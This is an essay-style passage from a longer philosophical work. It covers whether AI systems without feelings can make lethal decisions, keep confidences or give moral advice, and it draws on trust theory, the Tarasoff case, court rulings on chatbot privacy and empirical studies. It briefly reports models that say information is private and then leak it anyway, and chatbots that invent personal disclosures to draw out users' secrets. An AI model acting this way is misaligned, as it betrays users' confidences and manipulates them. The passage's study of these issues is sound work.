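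Many ordinary weapons seem to violate dignity in the same way. A gunner who shells a position 20 kilometres away may know nothing about the people there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Heyns could reply that somebody at least decided to fire the shell, and that many countries have banned anti-personnel mines. But soldiers also kill out of hatred, and it is hard to see how being killed by someone who despises him respects a man's dignity more than being killed by a machine that has no attitude towards him.

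The objection is strongest against a weapon that matches a target to a pattern and fires, because nobody has considered whether this particular person should die. An artificial moral agent of the kind Semler imagines would consider it. That leaves only the second part of Heyns's argument, that whoever decides to kill should be mortal too and have to live with having done it. This is close to what Semler says about Eleanor's commander, except that Heyns applies it to the people on the other side, who have no relationship with the decision-maker and would presumably much rather survive. If the machine spared more of them than a human would, they would have little reason to insist on a human.

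Heyns called on governments to adopt national moratoria on such weapons while they worked out international rules. Governments began discussing the weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up further consultations. By then the UN Secretary-General had already asked countries to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. The vote doesn't show that countries agree on a ban, and they can support restrictions for reasons unrelated to dignity, such as the fear that the weapons will hit the wrong people.

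## Telling secrets to an agent that does not feel

Suppose Eleanor has started having panic attacks and hasn't told her commander. She could confide in Tom, a friend in her unit, or in a chatbot on her phone. Either might later have to decide whether to tell someone else, for example if the army is about to send her on an operation where a panic attack could get people killed. Keeping a secret is therefore a moral decision, which Eleanor leaves to whichever of them she tells.

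### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on his habits, not his good will. When we trust someone, we depend on her good will, so she can betray us.

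Baier adds that we usually trust someone with a particular thing and give her some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple goes beyond what the parents trusted her with, even if she means well. Similarly, a friend we confide in shouldn't normally try to solve our troubles without asking us. She should listen and keep them to herself, though she has some discretion about when to share them unless we swear her to absolute secrecy.

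Karen Jones developed this into an account of trust as an affective attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that, on her early view, we trust someone when we are optimistic about her goodwill and expect her to be moved by the thought that we are counting on her. An earlier edition of the entry quotes Jones as saying that this optimism "restricts the inferences we will make" about what the other person will do. If Eleanor trusts Tom and sees him talking quietly to the commander, she won't assume that he is talking about her.

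The attitude Jones describes belongs to the person who trusts, so it doesn't directly require the confidant to feel anything. If goodwill means friendly feeling, an unfeeling machine cannot have it, but if it includes conscientiousness, perhaps a machine could. Jones later gave up the account because she thought the narrow meaning of goodwill left out too much and the broad one covered almost any good motive.

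Katherine Hawley avoids this problem by defining trust in a way that doesn't require any particular motive. On her view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* discusses, we trust people to keep their commitments. If a colleague always brings too much lunch, you might come to rely on eating his leftovers. He doesn't betray you by finishing his lunch one day, because he never committed to leaving you any.

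Lisa Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, requires even less of a machine. Her example is a delivery robot crossing a narrow bridge. It learns from a judge's corrections that somebody drowning is a reason to attempt a rescue, that somebody standing on the bridge is a reason not to barge across, and which reason takes priority when they conflict. Other parts of the system then make it act on the resulting obligation. Dargasz accepts that trustworthiness normally requires a motive, which machines lack in the human sense. But she proposes that a machine can be morally trustworthy if it is reliably competent and consistently willing to meet its obligations.

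The robot's "willingness" comes from a design that binds it to its own conclusions, so Baier would probably say that Eleanor was only relying on it. Eleanor might not mind, because if she mainly wants her secret kept, a machine that reliably keeps it is better than a well-meaning friend who talks when he drinks. However, Dargasz tested her prototype in small simulated worlds, and it is much harder to specify when a commander should be told about a soldier's panic attacks than to specify, in such a world, that somebody is in the water.

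Semler thinks we might entrust our secrets to a genuine artificial moral agent, because it would take its obligation seriously when deciding whether to reveal them. She doesn't think we can expect this of an existing companion program such as Replika, which in her view has no mental states and doesn't respond to moral reasons. Hawley's account helps to explain the difference. Semler's artificial agent could commit to keeping quiet, and would wrong Eleanor if it broke the commitment for no good reason. It is much less clear that anyone has made a promise when a companion program produces the sentence "your secret is safe with me".

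### What a confidant's feelings add

Tom would feel terrible if he hurt Eleanor, which gives him a reason to keep her secret when he is tempted to tell it. But most of the temptation also comes from his feelings. People give away secrets because they are angry, want to impress somebody or can't bear to worry alone. A machine without these feelings may not need the fear of hurting her to keep her secret.

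Loyalty is harder to replace. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a philosophical paper responding to the tradition Baier started, argues that only some breaches of trust are betrayals. An author who promises an article to a journal and never writes it lets the editor down. If he writes it but sends it to a rival journal, the editor may feel betrayed, because their project depended on loyalty. Loyalty involves putting one commitment ahead of others.

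A machine could put Eleanor first in this sense if its designers built it to. It might refuse to tell the commander about her panic attacks even if the commander used the same program and asked directly. But Tom could get into trouble for keeping her secret, and his willingness to risk that shows her how much she matters to him. The machine risks nothing by refusing, so its refusal doesn't show her that she matters to it.

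Friends also tell each other secrets. If Tom replies that he has had panic attacks too, Eleanor learns that she isn't alone, and each of them now knows something the other wants kept quiet. A machine that feels nothing has no embarrassing secret to share in return.

An agent that does not feel can still imitate a personal disclosure. *When AI chatbots understand emotions* describes earlier research in which people told chatbots more, and trusted them more, when the chatbots revealed personal information first. The effect may depend on how much the chatbot reveals and what it looks like. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 university students talk to a scripted AI counsellor that revealed nothing about its own experiences, a little, or a lot. When the counsellor looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it revealed a little, and less close if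 it described deep emotions. When it looked human, their ratings generally rose as it revealed more.

These confidences had an effect even though a researcher had written them. This gives designers a reason to be careful, since a program can get people to reveal real secrets by sharing invented ones.

### Why people may tell a machine more

Some people confide in machines because they think machines feel nothing. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study of AI companion users, one participant valued talking without burdening anyone and reported filtering less than with a therapist. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of programs that encourage healthy habits, participants wrote about subjects as sensitive as a relative's death, and one felt comfortable doing so "because it is not an actual person".

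*It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, describes a 2014 experiment that separated what people believed about a machine from what it was. Participants answered a health interviewer who appeared as an animated woman on a screen. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled her and others that a person in the next room was watching and choosing her replies. Whichever they were told, a computer controlled her in some sessions and a hidden person did in others.

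Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and less effort to make a good impression. Who actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either. Of 239 recruits, 154 remained after the main exclusions, partly because the team dropped people who hadn't believed what they were told. These two results also depend on what participants said about themselves. But in a related paper from the same year, Lucas and colleagues found that people who thought they were alone with the computer disclosed more as well, according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*

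The lack of an audience may matter more here than the machine's lack of feeling. Gratch and colleagues mention an older technique in which an interviewer asks a question face to face, and the person writes the answer down and seals it in an envelope. This also makes people more honest, even though they know that somebody will read the answer later. Researchers could test whether feeling matters by telling some participants that a computer can be disgusted by what it hears and others that it cannot, while assuring both groups that no human is listening.

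More recent evidence is mixed. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation in which they had to say whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor online and 3.85 with a chatbot. People were clearly less willing to disclose to the chatbot than to the doctor in person, but the difference between the chatbot and the online doctor could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.150).

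The online comparison should isolate the effect of talking to a machine, but it didn't work very well. When Alsaad and colleagues asked participants whether they had chatted with a machine, the online doctor group averaged 5.12 out of 7, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92. Participants also only imagined the consultation, and people who expect to withhold something from a chatbot may still disclose it to one late at night.

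In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and rate what it would be like to share it with a person and with an AI. The differences below are measured in standard deviations of the gap between each person's two ratings.

| Quality | Rated higher | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Being judgmental | Human | 0.71 |
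| Emotional support | Human | 0.43 |
| Confidentiality | AI | 0.17 |
| Good advice | Neither | 0.01 |

So people expected to give up some support to avoid judgement. In two of the three studies that supplied these ratings, participants then talked to a partner for five minutes. They had said whether they wanted a human or an AI, but Shi and colleagues assigned them one at random and told them which they had. Only people who had wanted the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had wanted a human.

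A 28-day study of 981 people, which the team ran with OpenAI, also found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. If Eleanor gets used to telling the chatbot first, Tom may never hear about the panic attacks.

People sometimes confide very serious problems to chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined chat histories donated by users. Among conversations in which users revealed a lot, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. People who used chatbots for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, especially if they disclosed more, though this may be because unhappy people have more to confide.

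### When a confidant should tell

If a man tells a chatbot that he is going to kill his former girlfriend on Friday, the chatbot would be failing her if it kept his secret, whatever it had promised him.

American therapists have faced this problem since the case of Tatiana Tarasoff. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained the student, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning that person or calling the police. One judge objected that patients would stop confiding in therapists, who would then have less chance to prevent violence.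 Other states have since adopted different rules, and some allow therapists to warn but don't require it.

A therapist might act faster because she is frightened for the woman, or hesitate because she is fond of her patient. Neither feeling helps her judge whether he means what he said. To decide well, she has to distinguish a plan from a fantasy, work out who is in danger, and choose a step that protects the woman without revealing more of what he said than necessary. An agent without feelings could in principle do all of this.

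The number of users makes the decision harder for a chatbot. A therapist knows her patients, while a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write thrillers or say things they don't mean. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a murder. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users will flag 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. Sending every name to the police would be a disaster, so somebody has to look more closely at the flagged users first.

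OpenAI described a system of this kind in August 2025. It said that when it detects users planning to harm others, a small team reviews their conversations and can ban the users. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to somebody else, the company may tell the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This resembles a therapist's duty in some ways, but it was the company's own policy, and it did not commit the company to telling the police.

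A case in Canada shows how difficult it is to set the threshold for telling the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, as the Wall Street Journal later reported, but the company decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then said it had changed its criteria and would now report such an account.

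Nobody can be sure that a report would have prevented the shooting. People decided not to make one, and they could presumably feel how serious that decision was. A better threshold for reporting, or more information about the user, might have helped more than a confidant with feelings.

### Keeping information where it belongs

Most decisions about secrets are routine. Suppose Eleanor has told her AI assistant about her panic attacks. If she asks it to write to the army's travel office about changing a flight, it should not mention them. If she asks it to summarise her health for a new doctor, it probably should. This follows the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of "contextual integrity", that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which somebody shared it.

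Early tests found that language models were bad at keeping secrets. In 2023 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues reported that GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the cases where people would not have done so, and ChatGPT in 57%. In 2024 Yijia Shao and colleagues compared models' answers to questions about privacy with their behavior in tasks such as writing an email. Models often answered correctly about what was appropriate to share, then leaked the information anyway. GPT-4 leaked information in about 26% of cases even when instructed to protect privacy.

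In Dargasz's terms, knowing that a fact is private belongs to competence, while consistently leaving it out of the email is closer to willingness. A model can have the competence without the willingness, and a user who only asks it about privacy won't notice that the willingness is missing.

An agent also has to keep secrets for a long time. CIMemories, a test that Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2025, gives models stored memories about a user and then a series of tasks. The share of private details that GPT-5 had revealed inappropriately rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Models with fewer leaks often achieved this by leaving out information that the task needed, as an assistant would if it left a user's panic attacks out of a message to their doctor. Newer models may do better, but a test that uses each secret only once would make almost any of them look safer than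 it is.

These tests mostly measure whether a model respects the user's expectations. They don't cover cases where a secret should be revealed against the user's wishes. Eleanor's panic attacks might become such a case the day before an operation, and a good confidant would probably first urge her to tell the commander herself.

### The program and the company

Even a perfectly discreet program can't keep Eleanor's secret if the company that runs it stores the conversation. Employees may review it, hackers may steal it and a court may order the company to hand it over. In May 2025 the court in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The general order ended that September.

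Some users seem to make this distinction themselves. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study of chatbots for sexual health, found that people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that would identify them. This is sensible because an embarrassing fact does less harm if nobody knows whose it is. The precaution helps less if someone talks to a companion every day through an account in her own name.

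US law does not protect conversations with a chatbot the way it protects conversations with a therapist. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot normally force a licensed psychotherapist to reveal confidential conversations with a patient. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in July 2025 that people who use ChatGPT as a therapist have no comparable protection, and said he thought they should.

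In *United States v. Heppner*, a man facing fraud charges had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare material about his defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that prosecutors could use the material. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed, so the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality. The separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply either, because his lawyers had not told him to use Claude.

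In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman representing herself had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the judge refused to make her hand over the material. He treated ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not amount to showing her work to the other side. The two rulings may be consistent, because she was acting as her own lawyer. But neither gives general protection to people who tell a chatbot about their panic attacks.

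Neither ruling depended on whether the chatbot felt anything. A legislature could protect conversations with AI therapists without settling that question, just as *Jaffee* protects a patient even if her therapist is bored. It would have to decide which programs qualified and whether they had a duty like the one in Tarasoff's case. It would also have to restrict what the company could do with the conversations, because keeping them out of court would not stop the company from reading them.

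## Relying on a machine's moral judgement

After telling a chatbot about her panic attacks, Eleanor might ask it whether she has a duty to tell her commander. She could weigh its answer as one opinion or simply do what it recommends. Most people object to machines making moral decisions, yet they can rate a machine's moral advice highly and let it change their own answers.

### The aversion to machines as decision-makers

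*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of online workers in the United States and Canada. In most of them, participants read about a decision that either a person or a computer had to make. They then rated whether this decision-maker was appropriate, should be the one to decide, and should be forbidden from deciding. Their answers gave a score from 1 to 5, where a higher score meant a more acceptable decision-maker.

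| Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | Misses him and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Risky surgery on a child | He dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| The same surgery | He recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |

These are big gaps, ranging from 0.62 standard deviations for the successful surgery to 1.61 for parole.

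In the surgery case, a car has hit a boy and damaged his spinal cord. An operation could save him from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. People preferred the doctor to the computer even when the boy recovered completely. Another study compared the failed drone strike with one that killed the terrorist and only slightly injured bystanders. Both decision-makers scored higher after the success, but the gap between them did not change significantly.

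So bad results alone don't explain the aversion. It could still be a worry about competence, because one good result doesn't show that the machine would do well next time.

Bigman and Gray think people object to machines making moral decisions partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. In the parole study, participants rated the computer at 2.73 out of 5 for its capacity to think and 1.20 for its capacity to feel. They rated the human parole committee at 3.88 and 3.70. Both ratings helped explain the aversion statistically in the parole, drone and failed surgery studies, but only the rating for thinking did so when the surgery succeeded. These are correlations, and someone who already dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may rate it low on both capacities for that reason.

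To test feeling more directly, the researchers played people a recording of the medical computer. Some heard it say in an expressive voice that it had emotions, and others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive version scored 2.43 for acceptability and the flat version 2.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But hardly anybody seems to have believed the computer had emotions, since the expressive version's rating for feeling was only 1.95 out of 5.

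In a study about a human officer, people found it more acceptable for him to decide on a drone strike when he was described as having a high capacity for feeling (3.24) rather than a low one (2.76). His capacity to think had a similar effect. This study is Bigman and Gray's best evidence that people want a decision-maker to feel, because the officer was human in every version.

Bigman and Gray studied only North Americans and wondered whether people elsewhere would react differently. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) describes two experiments in China, with 254 and 269 participants. These participants also preferred that a human driver make the decision rather than an AI. More than half of those in the first experiment said they had experience with fully self-driving vehicles, so familiarity doesn't seem to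 remove the aversion.

### How much accuracy people would give up

Bigman and Gray also asked people to choose between the doctor and the computer for Jason's operation. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. This doesn't establish a strong rejection of Indifference, because a slight preference is enough to decide a tie, and this computer was not the genuine moral agent that Semler has in mind.

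Most people (72%) chose the computer when its success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. They would evidently give up a human decision-maker for an improvement of 20 percentage points. The other 28% preferred the doctor even though his decisions went wrong five times as often.

The result was different when each person rated only one decision-maker. Everyone read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, but an expert computer with a 95% success rate did not score significantly better than one with 75%. People rated an average doctor slightly above the expert computer (2.94 against 2.63), though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.067). A hospital might therefore persuade most patients by showing them its machine's success rate beside the doctors' rate, but few by advertising the machine's rate alone.

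Every decision in the nine studies had moral content. Perhaps people object to machines making any serious decision, in which case the aversion has less to do with morality than the paper's title suggests.

### Do people want machines that feel?

People who object that a machine can't feel may not want one that can. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) asked 271 Swedish speakers to imagine a robot in one of six jobs and rate from 0 to 100 how much they wanted it to have each of 12 abilities. Six involved thinking, such as planning and reasoning logically, and six involved feeling, such as happiness, pain and panic.

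Companion robots averaged highest for feeling, at 41.6. The other five kinds, including surgical and military robots, averaged between 24.9 and 28.6. The averages for thinking were much higher, at 58.5 for cleaning robots and about 69 to 76 for the rest.

Forty-six of the 84 people who left usable comments wanted a robot without emotions. Some found the idea of an emotional robot frightening, and one compared owning such a robot to owning a slave. Seven people wanted the robot to understand human feelings without having feelings of its own, which is what the Andersons recommend.

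The findings of Nääs and colleagues leave open whether people care if a military commander feels anything. Their list of feelings included "intense urges" and panic, which people wouldn't want in a surgeon either, but not compassion or guilt. They also asked only about robots. Someone might want a human commander to feel the weight of his orders and still dislike the idea of building a robot that does.

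### Enforcing a rule that somebody else made

People are more comfortable with a machine that applies moral rules than with one that makes them. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) described companies that had put either an AI system or an executive in charge of checking that their business was ethical. In the first study, 259 people were slightly more willing to buy a company's shoes if the AI did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale).

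The difference was larger for a bank. On a scale that combined willingness to use the bank with how appropriate the checking seemed, the AI scored 5.24 and the executive 4.21. People also suspected the AI less of having ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36).

The executive was at a disadvantage, because participants had read that the company paid its executives according to profit. Buying shoes is also a poor measure of whether someone thinks a machine should have moral authority. The last study dealt with both problems by replacing the executive with a named person and asking 302 Americans whether that person or an AI would produce more ethical results at a clothing company. They answered on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI).

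The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing labour standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. People were more open to an AI enforcing standards than setting them, but on average they leaned slightly towards the human in both jobs. When asked why, 35% of the people who considered enforcement mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered setting the standards. In the second group, 52% said that moral matters need a human.

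To test whether beliefs about motives explain the AI's advantage, Nyilasy and colleagues told some people that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics. This made people much less willing to buy from the company, but the AI's advantage stayed at about 0.3 points. People still thought the AI had better motives than the executive, so the test didn't show whether those beliefs explain the advantage.

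### Asking a machine for advice

An adviser has less power than an enforcer, and Bigman and Gray found that most people would accept a machine as an adviser. When they asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 4 chose the computer.

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 participants on systems that give explicitly moral advice. People trusted these systems less than human advisers. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, and they expected an AI to be utilitarian. Even people who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than they would with a human.

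Some of this distrust is reasonable. If an adviser recommends sacrificing a stranger to save five people, you may wonder what it would recommend if you were the stranger. But the participants in China generally preferred utilitarian decisions in the driving dilemmas, so the dislike of such decisions isn't universal.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

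The two findings are compatible. Myers and Everett's participants knew that the adviser was an AI, whereas Dillion and colleagues asked people to rate the advice without telling them who had written it. People can like advice and then trust it less when they learn that an AI wrote it. High ratings also don't show that the advice was right, because a model may just be good at writing answers that readers find agreeable.

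When people can choose whom to ask, they seem to consult machines mainly about facts. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 55 Colombian students 30 factual, emotional and moral questions, such as when the light bulb was invented or what to do about wanting revenge. For each question, the students chose whether to consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Overall, they chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. But they chose AI 74% of the time in a group of nine mostly factual questions, which implies that they chose it only about 9% of the time in the other 21.

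Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that people turn to AI because they distrust other people, but their evidence is thin. They used students' backgrounds and levels of trust to predict who would choose AI on three questions. The predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

### Following moral advice from a machine

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied whether people would go along with an AI's answers to moral dilemmas. Of the 165 participants in Russia, a control group answered without outside influence. The rest heard answers that mostly went against common moral views. Some heard them on a video call from six actors posing as participants. Others heard them from a supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. For a further group, the AI added a sentence or two of reasoning,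 such as an appeal to minimising harm.

The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the AI that didn't. It scored 1.23 on an index where lower numbers meant more conformity, compared with 1.56 for the AI without reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. The AI with reasons and the human majority did not differ significantly, but with roughly 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

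The index is also hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues describe it as the distance from the control group's answers, in which case a lower number should mean *less* conformity. Because no human group gave reasons, we also can't tell whether people were responding to the AI or to the arguments.

Participants answered aloud and also wrote down an answer privately. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with less than 3% in either AI group. People seem to have agreed aloud with the human majority to avoid standing out, while those who agreed with the AI probably meant it. One participant explained the difference by saying, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

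People may also not notice that a machine has influenced them. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that people tended to follow the chatbot's advice on moral dilemmas but underestimated how much the advice influenced them.

A person can consistently follow a machine's moral advice while refusing to let it decide, because an adviser's reasons can be good even if the adviser has no right to make the decision. Somebody considering a divorce may want a wise friend's opinion without wanting the friend to choose. She can ask for the reasons behind the opinion or reject it, and she is still the one who has to answer to her husband.

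This explanation works only if people consider the advice before they follow it. If Camilla always accepts the system's recommendation, her objection to machine decision-makers will not protect Fabiana.

### Acting on someone else's word

Suppose Eleanor tells her commander about the panic attacks only because the chatbot said she ought to. Philosophers call this moral deference. Many of them think something is wrong with it, although nobody would criticise Eleanor for deferring to a weather forecast.

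In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills, whose account of moral understanding Semler borrows, describes a woman who takes a reliable friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that the woman might know it is wrong. But the woman doesn't understand why, so she couldn't work out whether wearing leather is wrong too, and if she stops eating meat, she isn't acting for the right reasons.

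Robert Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that gives the correct answer to any moral question. He thinks relying on it would fall short of virtue, because a virtuous person's judgements fit with her feelings and her other beliefs. A user might obey the app when it tells her to be honest, but resent having to be, and see no reason to be honest the next time unless the app told her to.

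These losses fall on the person who defers, and David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that they can matter less than the risk to other people. Suppose Camilla would choose the right employee in 80 of every 100 dismissals and her adviser would in 95. If she insists on using her own judgement, 15 more people will wrongly lose their jobs. It would be hard to justify that to them by appealing to the value of her moral understanding.

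Enoch is right about cases like this, but deference can also deprive the person affected of an explanation. If Fabiana asks why she lost her job, Camilla can only tell her that the system recommended it. Camilla could avoid this by asking for the system's reasons and checking them against what she knows about both employees. She would then be using the advice to understand the decision, and might no longer need to defer.

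Advice from a machine can improve people's moral understanding only if the reasons it gives are good. In Venerina and colleagues' study, participants heard respectable moral principles used to support answers that most people would reject, and some found them enlightening. Researchers could test whether advice improves understanding by giving people a similar dilemma a week later, without the adviser and with one important detail changed.

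It is also hard to know that a moral adviser is right 95% of the time. Sarah McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, points out that we can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but have no independent check on a moral expert. Bigman and Gray's success rates avoid this difficulty because a hospital can count how many patients recover, whereas counting correct dismissals requires first judging which ones were correct.

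A person who defers to an adviser loses much the same thing whether or not the adviser feels anything. The woman who gave up meat would understand no more if her friend had wept while telling her about slaughterhouses, unless the tears helped her see what was wrong with slaughterhouses.

Feeling might affect whether the adviser is reliable, but it doesn't have to. A gas engineer who has lost his sense of smell can still warn a family about a leak if his detector works. Similarly, a machine could identify cruelty without having felt pain, perhaps because it has learned from the writing of people who have. Even if Véliz is right that it wouldn't understand cruelty, it could still be worth listening to. The lack of feeling is more worrying when a problem is new and nobody has written much about it, because we have less reason to think the machine is reliable.

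### When aversion is a reason not to delegate

If most people objected to a hospital's plan to let a machine decide about operations, whether the hospital should go ahead would depend partly on their reasons. Some people wrongly assume that the machine makes more mistakes. The hospital should correct them, and Bigman and Gray's side-by-side comparison suggests that many would change their minds.

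Other objections are not about mistakes. One participant in Nääs and colleagues' study wrote that "individuals" who cannot be held accountable should not make moral decisions. A better success rate doesn't answer this objection. It would also be unfair to call the objection a prejudice, since it is close to what Semler and Shoemaker say about blame.

Some people may just find the idea creepy. This is a weak objection in itself, but if it kept patients away from the hospital, they could come to harm. That would justify introducing the machine slowly and offering an alternative, but not giving up on the machine permanently, because people can get used to things that once disturbed them.

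Patients have also objected to doctors for bad reasons, such as the doctor being a woman. A hospital that gave in to these objections wronged the doctors. On Semler's view, giving in to an aversion to machines doesn't wrong the machine. But it may harm other patients. At the success rates in Bigman and Gray's comparison, it would lead to 200 more failures in every 1,000 operations.

It also matters whose decision it is. Bigman and Gray's participants were judging a stranger's operation and had nothing at stake. A competent adult can refuse to let a machine decide about her own surgery for any reason, but onlookers' aversion to machines making such decisions is no reason to deny the machine to a patient who wants it. Jason cannot choose and nobody can reach his parents, so the hospital should do whatever is best for him. It is hard to see how other people's discomfort could justify a much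 higher risk of failure.

Parole is different because the board acts for the public, who have a legitimate interest in how it decides. But a prisoner has much more at stake than most voters, and he might prefer a machine to a board that dislikes him. The public's aversion is a reason to consult people and explain the system before using it, but it shouldn't automatically outweigh evidence that the machine treats prisoners more fairly.

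Public approval can also be mistaken. People who trust an AI inspector because it has no ulterior motives may forget that the company chose it, and that the managers who decide what it inspects may well have bonuses to protect.
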